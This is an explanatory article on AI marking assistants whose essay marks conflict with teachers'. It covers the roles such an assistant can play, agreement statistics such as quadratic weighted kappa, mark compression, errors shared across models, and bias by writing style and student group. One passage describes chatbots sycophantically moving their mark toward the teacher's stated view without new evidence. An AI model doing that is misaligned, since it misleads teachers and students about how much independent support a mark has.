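# How an AI marking assistant should behave when its mark conflicts with a teacher's

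## Marks, markers and the ways an AI assistant takes part

An AI marking assistant is a computer system that proposes or checks marks for student work while a teacher remains involved. Because the teacher also marks the work, or at least answers for the result, the same work can receive two marks. For example, a teacher might give an undergraduate essay 72 out of 100 and the assistant might give it 61. British universities award a First, the top class, from 70 and an upper second from 60 to 69, so the teacher's mark makes the essay a First and the assistant's puts it near the bottom of the upper seconds. A gap of 11 marks is large on this scale. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities and found that the human marks had standard deviations of roughly 7 to 11. The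 gap between the teacher and the assistant is therefore about as large as a typical student's distance from the average, or larger.

Computers have scored essays since the 1960s. Early automated essay scoring systems used features that people chose by hand, such as the length of the text or the range of its vocabulary, and a statistical formula weighted those features to approximate human markers' marks. Williamson notes that such scoring is well established in two large admissions tests, the GRE and TOEFL, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that the English exams regulator Ofqual published in January 2026. Uto's *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) recounts how neural networks began to learn their own features from marked essays in the 2010s, and how it became standard to take BERT, a language model from Google, and train it further on essays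 with known marks. The newest method needs no marked essays. Someone gives a general language model the mark scheme and the essay and asks for a mark. The older engines returned the same mark for the same essay every time, and most could handle only the task they had learned. A general model will mark an essay on any question and can discuss the mark it gave, but it may give a different mark on a second run.

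Far more teachers use AI than mark with it. In a YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers in June 2026, eight in ten used AI for their work, but only 8% of those users marked or graded with it (Kenney, *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*). The University of British Columbia found a similar 7% among 288 faculty members who used generative AI for teaching. The OECD's *Teaching for today’s world* reports a higher figure, 26% of the lower secondary teachers who used AI in 2024, but only about a third of teachers used AI at all, and the definition included older technologies as well as chatbots. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that 58% of US public school teachers receive no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, so many teachers whose marks conflict with an AI's will have no rule to consult.

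### Mark schemes and the missing answer key

A mark scheme is the written statement of what earns credit. Williamson distinguishes three types. An objective scheme specifies one correct answer, and the marker only checks for a match. With a points-based scheme, the marker counts particular creditworthy elements. Essays usually have a levels-based scheme, which describes several levels of performance in words. The marker decides which description fits the essay best, then chooses an exact mark within that level's range. Both steps require judgement, and two competent people can disagree at either.

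Levels-based schemes come in two forms. In holistic marking, a single description per level covers everything about the essay, and the marker forms one overall impression. In criterion-by-criterion marking, which specialists call analytic, the marker judges each aspect separately and then combines the results. The form of the scheme affects how much anyone can learn from a conflict. Suppose the 72 and the 61 each came from four criteria worth 25 marks apiece:

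| Criterion | Teacher | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 20 | 13 |
| Use of evidence | 18 | 15 |
| Structure | 17 | 16 |
| Language | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 72 | 61 |

Seven of the eleven marks of difference concern the argument, so the teacher can go back to the essay with a specific question. Holistic marking would give only two totals, with no way to tell where the markers differed. The breakdown can also reveal conflicts that totals hide, since two markers may both give 65 for quite different things.

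A marker can be called accurate or inaccurate on a multiple-choice question because it has an answer key, which an essay does not. Williamson observes that where marking involves subjectivity there may be a range of legitimate marks, and that comparing a mark with the senior examiner's measures agreement with that examiner rather than accuracy, even if the exam board declares the senior examiner's mark "definitive". Experienced markers do not agree especially well. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of UK psychology degrees in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across the compulsory units.

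The usual way out is to define the deserved mark statistically. In the model that Uto takes from classical test theory, the mark $X_{ij}$ that marker $j$ gives to essay $i$ is

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $T_i$, the "true score", is the average mark that the whole population of suitable markers would give, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is that marker's error on that essay. Nobody can observe $T_i$. What an institution can do is have several experts mark the essay independently and take the mean as a reference mark, the best available estimate of what the work deserves. If one marker's errors have a standard deviation of 6 marks, the mean of two independent markers has an error of about 4.2 and the mean of four an error of 3. The error shrinks but it never reaches zero. There is a further catch in the definition. A leaning that all the markers share, say towards a fashionable style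 of argument, is part of $T_i$ and does not count as error at all.

### Four roles for the assistant

What it means for the two marks to conflict depends on who saw what, and when.

The assistant may propose a mark first. If the teacher sees a 61 beside the essay, reads it, and changes the mark to 72, the conflict appears as a correction. Some disagreement stays hidden in this arrangement because of anchoring, the tendency to judge closer to a mark one has already seen. A teacher who would have given 72 alone might settle on 66 after seeing the 61, and the recorded gap would then be five marks instead of eleven.

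Alternatively, the assistant may act as a second marker, with neither marker seeing the other's mark until both have finished. The conflict is then a difference between two independent marks, and the institution can decide in advance how large a difference matters. It must also decide how to settle the final mark. Williamson describes schemes that average the human and machine marks, weight them into a composite, or send the essay to another human marker when the gap passes a threshold. Under a plain average, marks of 72 and 61 become 66.5. The student then loses the First that the 72 would have earned, although neither marker judged the essay to be worth 66.5.

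When the assistant checks the teacher's mark, the teacher's 72 stands. The assistant's 61 is only a check score, used to decide whether another human should read the work, and never enters the student's result. A conflict flags the mark for a second look, and the teacher may see the flag without seeing the 61. If the gap is below the threshold, nobody is told. Conflicts may also be better evidence about the marker than about any one essay, and Williamson suggests that markers could be sent for further training when discrepancies reach a certain size. Designers still have to decide whether the assistant sees the 72 before it marks the work, because if it does, its mark is no longer an independent reading.

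Finally, the assistant may discuss the mark in conversation. The teacher pastes the essay into a chatbot, writes that it seems worth about 72, and asks for a view. The assistant answers 61, the teacher objects, and the assistant either keeps its mark or changes it. Its final mark may depend more on the teacher's objections than on the essay, because language models are prone to sycophancy: they tend to shift their answers towards what the user appears to believe, without any new evidence. If the assistant moves to 72 after the teacher has twice said 72, its agreement adds very little support to the teacher's mark, though it would have added a good deal if the assistant had reached 72 without seeing the teacher's mark.

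### Measuring agreement

Judging how seriously to take a machine mark of 61 requires a record of how the assistant's marks compare with human marks over many essays. Researchers use several measures to compare them, and these can rank the same two assistants in opposite orders. The invented marks below show how. Essay 1 is the essay from the case.

| Essay | Teacher | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
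| 1 | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| 2 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| 3 | 62 | 62 | 57 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 53 |
| 5 | 52 | 56 | 47 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the two marks are identical. It is two out of five for Assistant A and none for Assistant B. This measure depends heavily on the scale. Two of the universities in the study by Corsi and colleagues allowed only 17 different marks between 0 and 100, which makes exact matches more likely than if every whole number were available. Corsi and colleagues therefore also counted marks within three points of each other and marks in the same degree class.

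Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, regardless of direction. It is (11 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 5 = 3.6 marks for Assistant A and 5 for Assistant B. Signed bias is the average gap with direction included, so gaps above and below can cancel. It is −2 for Assistant A and −5 for Assistant B.

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. Assistant B's marks are always five below the teacher's, but their correlation with the teacher's marks is a perfect 1, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. Students marked by Assistant B would still have good reason to complain, because three of the five essays drop a class. Assistant A has a correlation of 0.79 but changes the class of only one essay.

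The measure that studies of language-model essay scoring report most often, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and it penalises large gaps much more than small ones. In an example from *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026), giving a 5 to an essay that deserves a 6 is a far milder fault than giving it a 0. QWK makes the second error 36 times as costly as the first. The formula in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) simplifies to

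$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x,y} (x-y)^2 \, P_{xy}}{\sum_{x,y} (x-y)^2 \, R_{xy}}$$

$P_{xy}$ is the share of essays to which one marker gave $x$ and the other $y$, and $R_{xy}$ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were paired at random. The top of the fraction is the average squared gap between the two markers' marks, and the bottom is the average squared gap under random pairing. The full version also divides every squared gap by a constant that depends on the length of the scale, but this constant cancels.

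For Assistant A, the squared gaps are 121, 9, 0, 0 and 16, which total 146 and average 29.2. The essay from the case accounts for 121 of that total. Pairing each of the teacher's five marks with each of the assistant's five gives 25 pairs, whose average squared gap is 57.2, so QWK is 1 − 29.2/57.2, or 0.49. For Assistant B, every squared gap is 25, the average across all 25 pairs is 117.8, and QWK is 0.79.

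| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Same degree class | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Correlation | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| QWK | 0.49 | 0.79 |

An approximation that Uto uses makes it clear where the points go:

$$\text{QWK} \approx r \times \frac{2 s t}{s^2 + t^2 + d^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, $s$ and $t$ are the standard deviations of the two markers' marks, and $d$ is the difference between their average marks. The fraction falls below 1 whenever the two markers' marks differ in average or spread. Assistant B loses agreement only because its average is lower, so adding five marks to every essay would fix it completely. Adding a constant would not fix Assistant A's marks, because it orders the essays imperfectly and bunches its marks between 56 and 63, while the teacher's run from 52 to 72.

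By the conventional labels set out in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), Assistant B shows "substantial" agreement (0.60 to 0.80) and Assistant A only "moderate" (0.40 to 0.60). An institution should prefer B if it can correct the five-mark error, but A if it means to use the marks as they stand. *Beyond Holistic Scores* also warns that QWK is sensitive to how the marks are distributed. If the teacher's marks had been 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, an assistant that marked every essay exactly five marks lower would have scored 0.14, which counts as "poor", even though its errors would have been the same as Assistant B's.

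A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 1 is not a realistic target, because the reference mark is an estimate. Uto simulated two markers on a scale from 0 to 10 whose errors had a standard deviation of 2, and their QWK with each other averaged 0.68. An ideal scorer that knew every true score reached only 0.89 against the mean of the two marks, because that mean still contained the markers' errors.

### Accuracy, speech and authority

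All these figures describe an assistant's record over a set of essays, so they do not settle what should happen when a single essay has two marks, a 72 and a 61. People tend to treat three questions about such an essay as one: which mark is more accurate, what the assistant should say, and who decides.

The first question is which of the two marks is probably closer to the reference mark. The evidence is both markers' track records and the essay itself.

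What the assistant should say depends on how accurate its mark is, but also on how much of the teacher's time and attention it would take and what it might achieve. Suppose the teacher's mark is very probably the better one, but the assistant found no answer to the second half of the essay question. The teacher can check that in a minute, and the essay is only two marks above a class boundary, so the point is worth raising even though the assistant's 61 is probably wrong. But if the assistant has excellent grounds for preferring 63 to 62, it has no reason to interrupt the teacher.

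Institutions often settle who has authority over a mark, and responsibility for it, without considering whether that particular mark is accurate. Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole means of determining a student's mark in the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels. Williamson gives the requirement for human judgement as one reason, alongside the risks of bias, inaccuracy and opacity. Putting a teacher's name on the decision may not be enough, however. Williamson cites a legal argument that an AI system is the real decision-maker wherever a human accepts its output without challenge. On that view, if a teacher accepts the 61 without reading the essay, the AI has decided the mark.

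Problems arise when the question of who decides a mark is confused with the question of what the mark should be. The teacher's authority over the mark is a reason for the assistant to defer, in the sense of leaving the decision to the teacher, but not a reason to report 72 as its own estimate when its estimate is 61. Even strong evidence that 61 is the better mark would not entitle the assistant to enter it in the student's record. How much weight a machine mark deserves depends on what such marks measure.

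## What machine marks measure and where they go wrong

Teachers set an assessment to measure some ability or body of knowledge, which specialists call the construct. In a psychology essay, it might be the ability to build an argument from research findings. A mark is valid to the extent that it depends on the construct rather than on something that tends to accompany it. Agreement with human marks cannot establish that a mark is valid. Suppose one marker looks only at the argument and another only at the prose, and that the quality of the two correlates at 0.7 in this class. Their marks will also correlate at 0.7, a respectable figure for two human markers, even though the second ignores the arguments. They will disagree about students who argue well in plain sentences and students who write polished prose with little substance.

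Researchers worried about this long before language models. Corsi and colleagues cite two papers for the finding that automated systems could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers and colleagues, 2002) looked at ways to fool e-rater, the scoring engine of the American testing organisation ETS. The other paper is Perelman's *When "the state of the art" is counting words* (2014). The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes a 2012 study of the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, in which e-rater tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did. Some of these students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs, which the human raters easily recognised as off-topic.

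People had at least chosen e-rater's features and could list them. Generative AI appeals to testing organisations partly because it reduces the work of choosing features, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*. But without a list, an institution has to infer from the model's marks which features raise a score.

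### Three models at three universities

In October 2026, Corsi and colleagues published the fullest attempt to do this for university work. They used 761 psychology assignments from 50 modules at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, all of which already had formal marks. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment. The marking was zero-shot, meaning that the models saw no examples of marked work, as when a lecturer pastes an essay into a chatbot.

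The wording of the request might affect the marks, so the researchers wrote 27 versions of the prompt by combining three choices. The prompt could include no mark scheme, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full scheme. It could leave out the usual distribution of marks, state the share of work in each degree class, or state the shares and warn the model against bunching its marks. It could ask for a mark directly, ask the model to consider each criterion first, or ask it to choose a degree class before a mark. The researchers tested all 27 prompts with each model on 153 of the assignments. They then took the prompt with the smallest errors for each model and measured its accuracy on the other 608, so that a prompt's lucky results on the first set would not inflate the final figures.

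| University | Best QWK | Best rank correlation | Best agreement on degree class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.616 | 0.68 | 63% |
| Nottingham | 0.420 | 0.48 | 57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.345 | 0.43 | 37% |

Each figure is the best that any one model, or any combination of the three models, achieved at that university. The Cambridge correlation is within the range for pairs of human markers on comparable work, while the other two correlations are at the bottom of that range or below it. GPT-5.4 was the strongest single model at Cambridge by QWK and the weakest at Manchester Metropolitan.

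Changing the prompt improved accuracy less than one might hope, and sometimes reduced it. Giving the models the full mark scheme helped none of them, and it raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. Telling the models what share of work falls in each class cut the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark but did not reduce GPT's. A prompt's rank among the 27 at one university hardly predicted its rank at another, but chance may explain much of the difference because some rankings were based on as few as 27 assignments.

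The models did much better at Cambridge, and the researchers suspected this was because the Cambridge students had the narrowest range of grades. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that suspicion in May 2026, when it announced an earlier report from the same project, OpRaise. The October paper tested the idea. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan would shrink by 12% if the two had the same mix of grades. The other 88% came from differences in error on essays in the same class. For work with a human mark in the 60s, the average error was 2.4 marks at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. The study cannot show whether the assignments, the writing or the human marking caused this. Whatever the cause, a university cannot take another's results and adjust them for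 its own grade distribution.

### Compression

All three models pulled their marks towards the middle of the scale, a tendency known as compression. The average of their combined marks was 60.9. When two assignments were 10 marks apart according to the human markers, the machine marks were on average only 3 apart for Claude, 2.7 for Gemini and 2.5 for GPT (slopes of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25). The average gaps were therefore small in the middle and very large at both ends:

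| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

The models in this table gave an average First about 12 marks less than the human marker did. If a teacher gives an essay 72 and the assistant gives it 61, that gap of 11 should be expected from these models even when nothing is unusual about the essay or the teacher.

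Part of this pattern comes from sorting essays by their human marks, which puts some generously marked essays in the top group. Even a perfect marker, who knew every essay's true score, would give that group lower marks on average than the humans did, and so would seem to compress the marks. Under classical test theory, the perfect marker's slope equals the correlation between two independent human markers. If that correlation is 0.7 and the average mark is 63, essays with a human mark of 75 have an average true score of 63 + 0.7 × 12, or 71.4. The published correlations for UK psychology run from 0.47 to 0.93, so a perfect marker's slope would fall somewhere in that range. The models' slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 are well below it, so the models do compress marks, but the figure of 11.9 overstates how much they undervalue first-class work.

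Prompts that warned against bunching and told the models to use the full range of marks did not improve any model's accuracy, and slightly reduced Claude's. Corsi and colleagues also tried two arithmetic corrections, which they estimated on the 153 assignments and applied to the 608. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.39 marks to 6.71 and raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459. Stretching the marks as well, so that their mean and spread matched those of the human marks, raised QWK to 0.491 but increased the average error to 7.58, which is worse than with no correction.

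A simplified case makes it easier to see how both can happen. Let the human marks have a standard deviation $t$ of 10, let the machine marks have a standard deviation $s$ of 5 and the same average, and let the correlation $r$ be 0.5. The mean squared gap between the two sets of marks is

$$s^2 + t^2 - 2rst = 25 + 100 - 50 = 75$$

which makes the typical error about 8.7 marks. Doubling the spread of the machine marks changes the sum to 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, and the typical error to 10. Meanwhile QWK, by the approximation $r \times 2st/(s^2+t^2)$, goes up from 0.40 to 0.50. The stretch has moved the deserving essays towards the top of the scale, but it has moved the ones that the machine had misjudged just as far. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread that gives the smallest squared error is half the human spread, which is where the machine marks were to begin with. A marker who could not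 tell the essays apart very well, and who wanted to avoid large errors, would bunch marks in just this way. Better marks at the extremes would require better discrimination between essays, and no rescaling can supply that.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (March 2026) found that showing models examples of marked essays moved their average mark towards the human average but didn't make them better at ranking the essays. The human markers' own rankings were almost unrelated to one another (an average correlation of 0.054), so there was little agreed ranking for the models to reproduce. Anyone who compared only the distributions of human and model marks would have thought the examples had worked.

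Compression may occur only in the marking of longer writing. For short answers, *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that the models agreed with humans most on completely right or completely wrong answers and least on partly correct ones. Human raters agreed with each other about equally well across the whole range.

### Errors that the models share

A teacher who doubts one model's mark may ask another model. If three models err for unrelated reasons, their agreement is strong evidence, and averaging their marks removes much of the error. Corsi and colleagues tested whether three models' errors were unrelated. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, below the human mark on 43.3% and above it on 20.1%. If the errors had been independent, the models would have erred in the same direction on 18.8% of the assignments, given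 how often each marked high or low.

Compression alone would create some of this overlap, because every model marks Firsts too low. The researchers therefore compared errors among assignments with the same human mark, and the models' errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. If the errors of three markers correlate at 0.76, averaging their marks reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. The weighted average of the three models did not improve on the best single model's accuracy by more than chance could explain at any of the universities.

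The study had only one human mark per assignment. If a lecturer was too generous, three accurate models would all come out below the human mark, and the calculation would count that as shared model error. Some of the 63.4% may therefore be cases where the models were right, though the data can't show how many. Still, the models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks least, which suggests that their agreement is not a good sign of accuracy. If a teacher gives an essay 72 and three chatbots give it 61, 60 and 62, the second and third chatbot marks add little evidence to the first.

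Asking the same model again is even less informative. With the randomness setting at its minimum, Claude put 98% of 165 sampled assignments in the same degree class on all five runs, Gemini 99% and GPT 87%. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, likewise found that one or two runs were enough to make a model's marks consistent, but that further runs did not make them as accurate as human marks.

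### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

To find out what the marks depended on, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as its word count, range of vocabulary, readability and rate of errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, and the models' combined marks with 20. Many of the features overlap, so the researchers condensed them into six components. These components, together with the university, accounted for 11.1% of the variation in human marks and 32% to 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks.

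The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because human marks contain more random error than machine marks do, and nothing can predict random error. Dividing the 11.1% by the correlation between human markers corrects for this. Even the lowest published correlation, 0.47, raises the figure to only 24%.

Assignments that were longer, denser and richer in vocabulary tended to get higher marks from both humans and machines, but these features explained more of the variation in the machine marks. More complex sentences predicted higher machine marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks. A student could presumably gain marks from such an assistant by lengthening sentences, without improving the work in any way a lecturer would notice.

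These are correlations, and complex sentences might accompany a real merit that the human markers overlooked. An experiment can rule that out by changing the style and keeping the content. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version out of 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, style and informality.

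| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama | Marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes barely lowered marks in maths and programming. In essays, Llama took off nearly two marks out of ten for informal language, and Qwen more than one, although the instructions had told both to disregard it. Each figure comes from only 20 essays, both models are old, and a slangy rewrite of an essay may lose some precision along with its formality. Such a deduction is legitimate when the mark scheme gives credit for an academic style, as many do. It becomes a validity problem when the scheme gives no such credit, or when the model deducts marks under "argument" instead of "language".

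Not every study finds such a bias. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* reports that an early GPT-4 ranked students' answers as reliably as trained examiners did, with no detected preference for longer answers or for answers GPT had written.

### Newer models, trained scorers and school work

The results from the three universities cover only zero-shot marking in one discipline, on work volunteered by 125 students. Each assignment had a single mark, which the university had moderated but nobody had independently repeated. All three models have since been superseded, and Gemini 3 Flash was not Google's most capable model even then. It was used because the larger ones could not handle the volume. Studies that differ on these points report more mixed results, some of them much better.

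The most favourable study of machine marking concerns GCSEs, the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 mock-exam answers, each marked independently by two examiners. They compared the examiners' agreement with each other to each model's average agreement with the two examiners.

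| Subject | Best model | QWK, model with examiners | QWK, examiner with examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with examiners better than they agree with each other because a comparison between two examiners contains the random errors of both, while a consistent model adds little random error of its own. If two examiners have a QWK of $\rho$ with each other, a marker who knew every true score would have a QWK of roughly $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ with either of them. For English this is 0.79, so GPT-5.5's 0.75 is close to the most that any marker could achieve. A model that severely compressed its marks could not have scored so high, since QWK penalises a difference in spread.

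Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers, and their English result rests on eight questions and 899 answers. They also chose answers that spanned the full range of attainment, which tends to raise QWK, whereas university students' marks lie closer together because the students have already passed through selection. They did not examine whether the models rewarded the same qualities as the examiners. But the study has the two independent human marks that the university data lacked, and it shows that poor agreement is not a fixed property of language models.

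*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) also reports encouraging results from eight tasks in economics and medical education, in which students reasoned about online sources. On 91 of the 103 marking criteria, replacing one human rater with a model did not lower the group's agreement. When models replaced two of the raters, agreement tended to rise. That second result is harder to interpret, because models that share errors would agree with one another even when they were wrong. The researchers still recommend human review, and checks against human ratings for every task and criterion.

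Models differ most in how harshly they mark. In a preregistered study, Sunkavalli ran 12 models on 2,377 essays from two public collections. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. The models were about equally good at ranking essays, with correlations with human marks all between 0.47 and 0.56. The differences in harshness help to explain why studies disagree about whether AI marks too low or too high. The models at the three universities averaged 1.5 to 3.6 marks below the human markers, while Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers research that found the opposite. An institution can easily correct a model's marks if they are too high or too low by a constant amount.

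Training a model on marked essays helps with accuracy but does not eliminate compression. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's open model Gemma 3, trained on 480 TOEFL essays from two questions, to score 12,100 essays from eight other questions. Its QWK against the official low, medium and high classifications was 0.702, compared with 0.388 on the same collection for GPT-3, which had not been trained for the task. The model performed almost equally well on all eight questions, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to mark two topics. But it moved 42% of the low essays and 27% of the high ones into the medium band.

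### Asking which essay is better

Direct marking requires a model to do two things at once, to judge the essay and to place that judgement on a numerical scale. Comparative judgement removes the second task. The marker sees two essays and says only which is better, and a statistical model turns thousands of such decisions into a scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice for this purpose, the probability that essay A wins against essay B is

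$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two essays' positions on the scale. Essays in the same position each win half the time, and a lead of 2 units wins about 88% of the time. The computer finds the positions that best fit all the decisions. Nobody has to know what a 61 looks like, so a model's habit of giving middling marks has nothing to act on.

The gain from paired comparisons can be very large for a weak model. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that when Shibata and Miyamura (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on TOEFL essays, the QWK was 0.021 with direct scoring and 0.633 with paired comparisons. A model that already scores essays fairly well has much less to gain.

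No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* describes the method's use in schools. The company, which runs writing assessments, first asked a language model for marks and found some of them baffling, so it switched to comparisons. In four large assessments of pupils from Year 4 to Year 9, human judges' decisions matched the order on the AI's scale 80% to 85% of the time. Perfect agreement is impossible because many pairs are nearly equal. In one disagreement, the two pieces were one point apart on a scale with a standard deviation of about 40 points. The company and the schools reviewed the largest disagreements, about one decision in a thousand, and concluded that the human judge had been wrong in every one.

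That is the best evidence so far that an AI can catch a teacher's mistakes, but it comes from the provider, whose account mentions no steps to hide from reviewers which choice was the AI's. Reviewing the largest disagreements is also a good way to find gross errors, such as a tired judge picking the plainly weaker piece, but it is bad at finding a slight, consistent preference. A model that favours long sentences when it gives marks may well favour them when it compares two essays, which would skew the resulting scale even if no single decision looked absurd.

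### Differences between groups of students

A marker that rewards surface features will treat groups of students differently if their writing differs in those features. The best-known evidence concerns GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations old. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) reports research done at ETS, and The Hechinger Report published figures from a draft. GPT-4o scored 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12 on a scale from 1 to 6, with no information about the writers. It gave an average score of 2.8, while human raters gave 3.7. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students but about 1.1 for Asian American students, whose essays averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o.

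The researchers could not explain the extra penalty, but compression is one possible cause. The Asian American students had the highest human scores of any group, and GPT-4o rarely used the top of the scale. It gave only three essays a 6, while the human raters gave 732. If the machine score rose by only two-thirds of a point for every point on the human scale, a group 0.6 points above the average for all students would be 0.4 points above it on the machine's scale, which matches the difference between 3.2 and 2.8. This does not prove that compression was the cause, and compression would not make the penalty any fairer to the students. But the cause affects the remedy, because a model that scores all strong work too low needs a different correction from one that lowers scores because of something in a particular group's writing.

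Comparing students whose work received the same human score helps to separate the two. Gayed compared the trained Gemma model's scores by first language within each of the three official bands. In every band, the model scored writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The gap mattered most near the band boundaries. Of the essays that official raters had placed in the high band, the model put 86% of those by German speakers in that band, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

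The mix of training essays does not explain this, since Korean and Spanish speakers had contributed almost equal numbers and the model leaned in opposite directions for the two groups. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The bands are wide, so the German speakers in the high band may have written better essays than the Japanese speakers in it, which would make the model partly right. Or the model may respond to first-language habits of organisation and phrasing that the mark scheme does not mention. The public data contain only the bands, not the exact scores that could show which explanation is correct.

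Some older systems instead gave Asian students higher marks than human raters did. E-rater did this for East Asian test-takers, and The Hechinger Report mentions a scorer from a 2021 competition, built on the language model BERT, that did it for Asian Americans on a reading test. An institution therefore cannot predict from earlier systems which students a new assistant will favour. These studies also all use human marks as the standard, so they could not detect a prejudice that the human raters and the machine share.

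## Working out which mark is more likely to be right

Teachers make marking errors too, so an assistant's mark of 61 could in principle reveal a mistake in a teacher's mark of 72. Whether it does depends on how often teachers are wrong by that much and how well the assistant can detect such errors.

### How closely human markers agree

Meadows and Billington, researchers at the English exam board AQA, reviewed nearly a century of research on human marking in *A review of the literature on marking reliability* (2005). Many of the studies found poor agreement on essays. In 1936 Hartog and Rhodes found that correlations between pairs of history examiners ran from −0.41 to 0.85 and averaged 0.44. Laming (1990) analysed a university exam in which neither marker saw the other's marks. The correlations were 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and 0.13 to 0.37 in another. Dracup (1997) reported correlations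 of 0.47 to 0.93 for compulsory units in psychology. Correlations were lower for the optional units, and in some of them the two sets of marks had no reliable relationship. In physics and electronic engineering, by contrast, correlations were usually 0.9 or above.

Laming concluded that the marks in the worse year were too imprecise to support the degree classes awarded, but Dracup concluded that degree classes were adequately reliable, because the first and second markers' averages across all of a student's units correlated at 0.93. The two conclusions are compatible, since errors on separate pieces of work partly cancel over a whole degree. This cancelling doesn't help when a marking assistant and a teacher disagree about a single essay.

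Some published figures probably overstate how much markers agree. *Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments* describes a common form of double marking in which the second marker can see the first marker's grade. A correlation between such marks partly measures how willing the second marker is to go along with the first.

More recent evidence comes from school exams in England, where exam boards slip answers with known marks, or "seeds", into examiners' ordinary work. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed about 16 million markings of seeds from summer 2017 and estimated the probability that a student receives the grade that the senior examiners' marks would produce. It was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. This standard is strict because it allows only one correct mark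 for each answer. In every qualification, more than 95% of students could expect the senior examiners' grade or one next to it.

Schools can also ask for a review. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools challenged 4.6% of the 6.5 million grades awarded in summer 2025, and that the boards changed 24% of the challenged grades, nearly all upwards. The 24% figure can't be used as an error rate for marking in general, because schools choose which grades to challenge and presumably favour students just below a boundary. The changes in marks were mostly small. Of the reviewed marks for individual GCSE papers and coursework, 63% did not change, and only about 4% moved by five marks or more.

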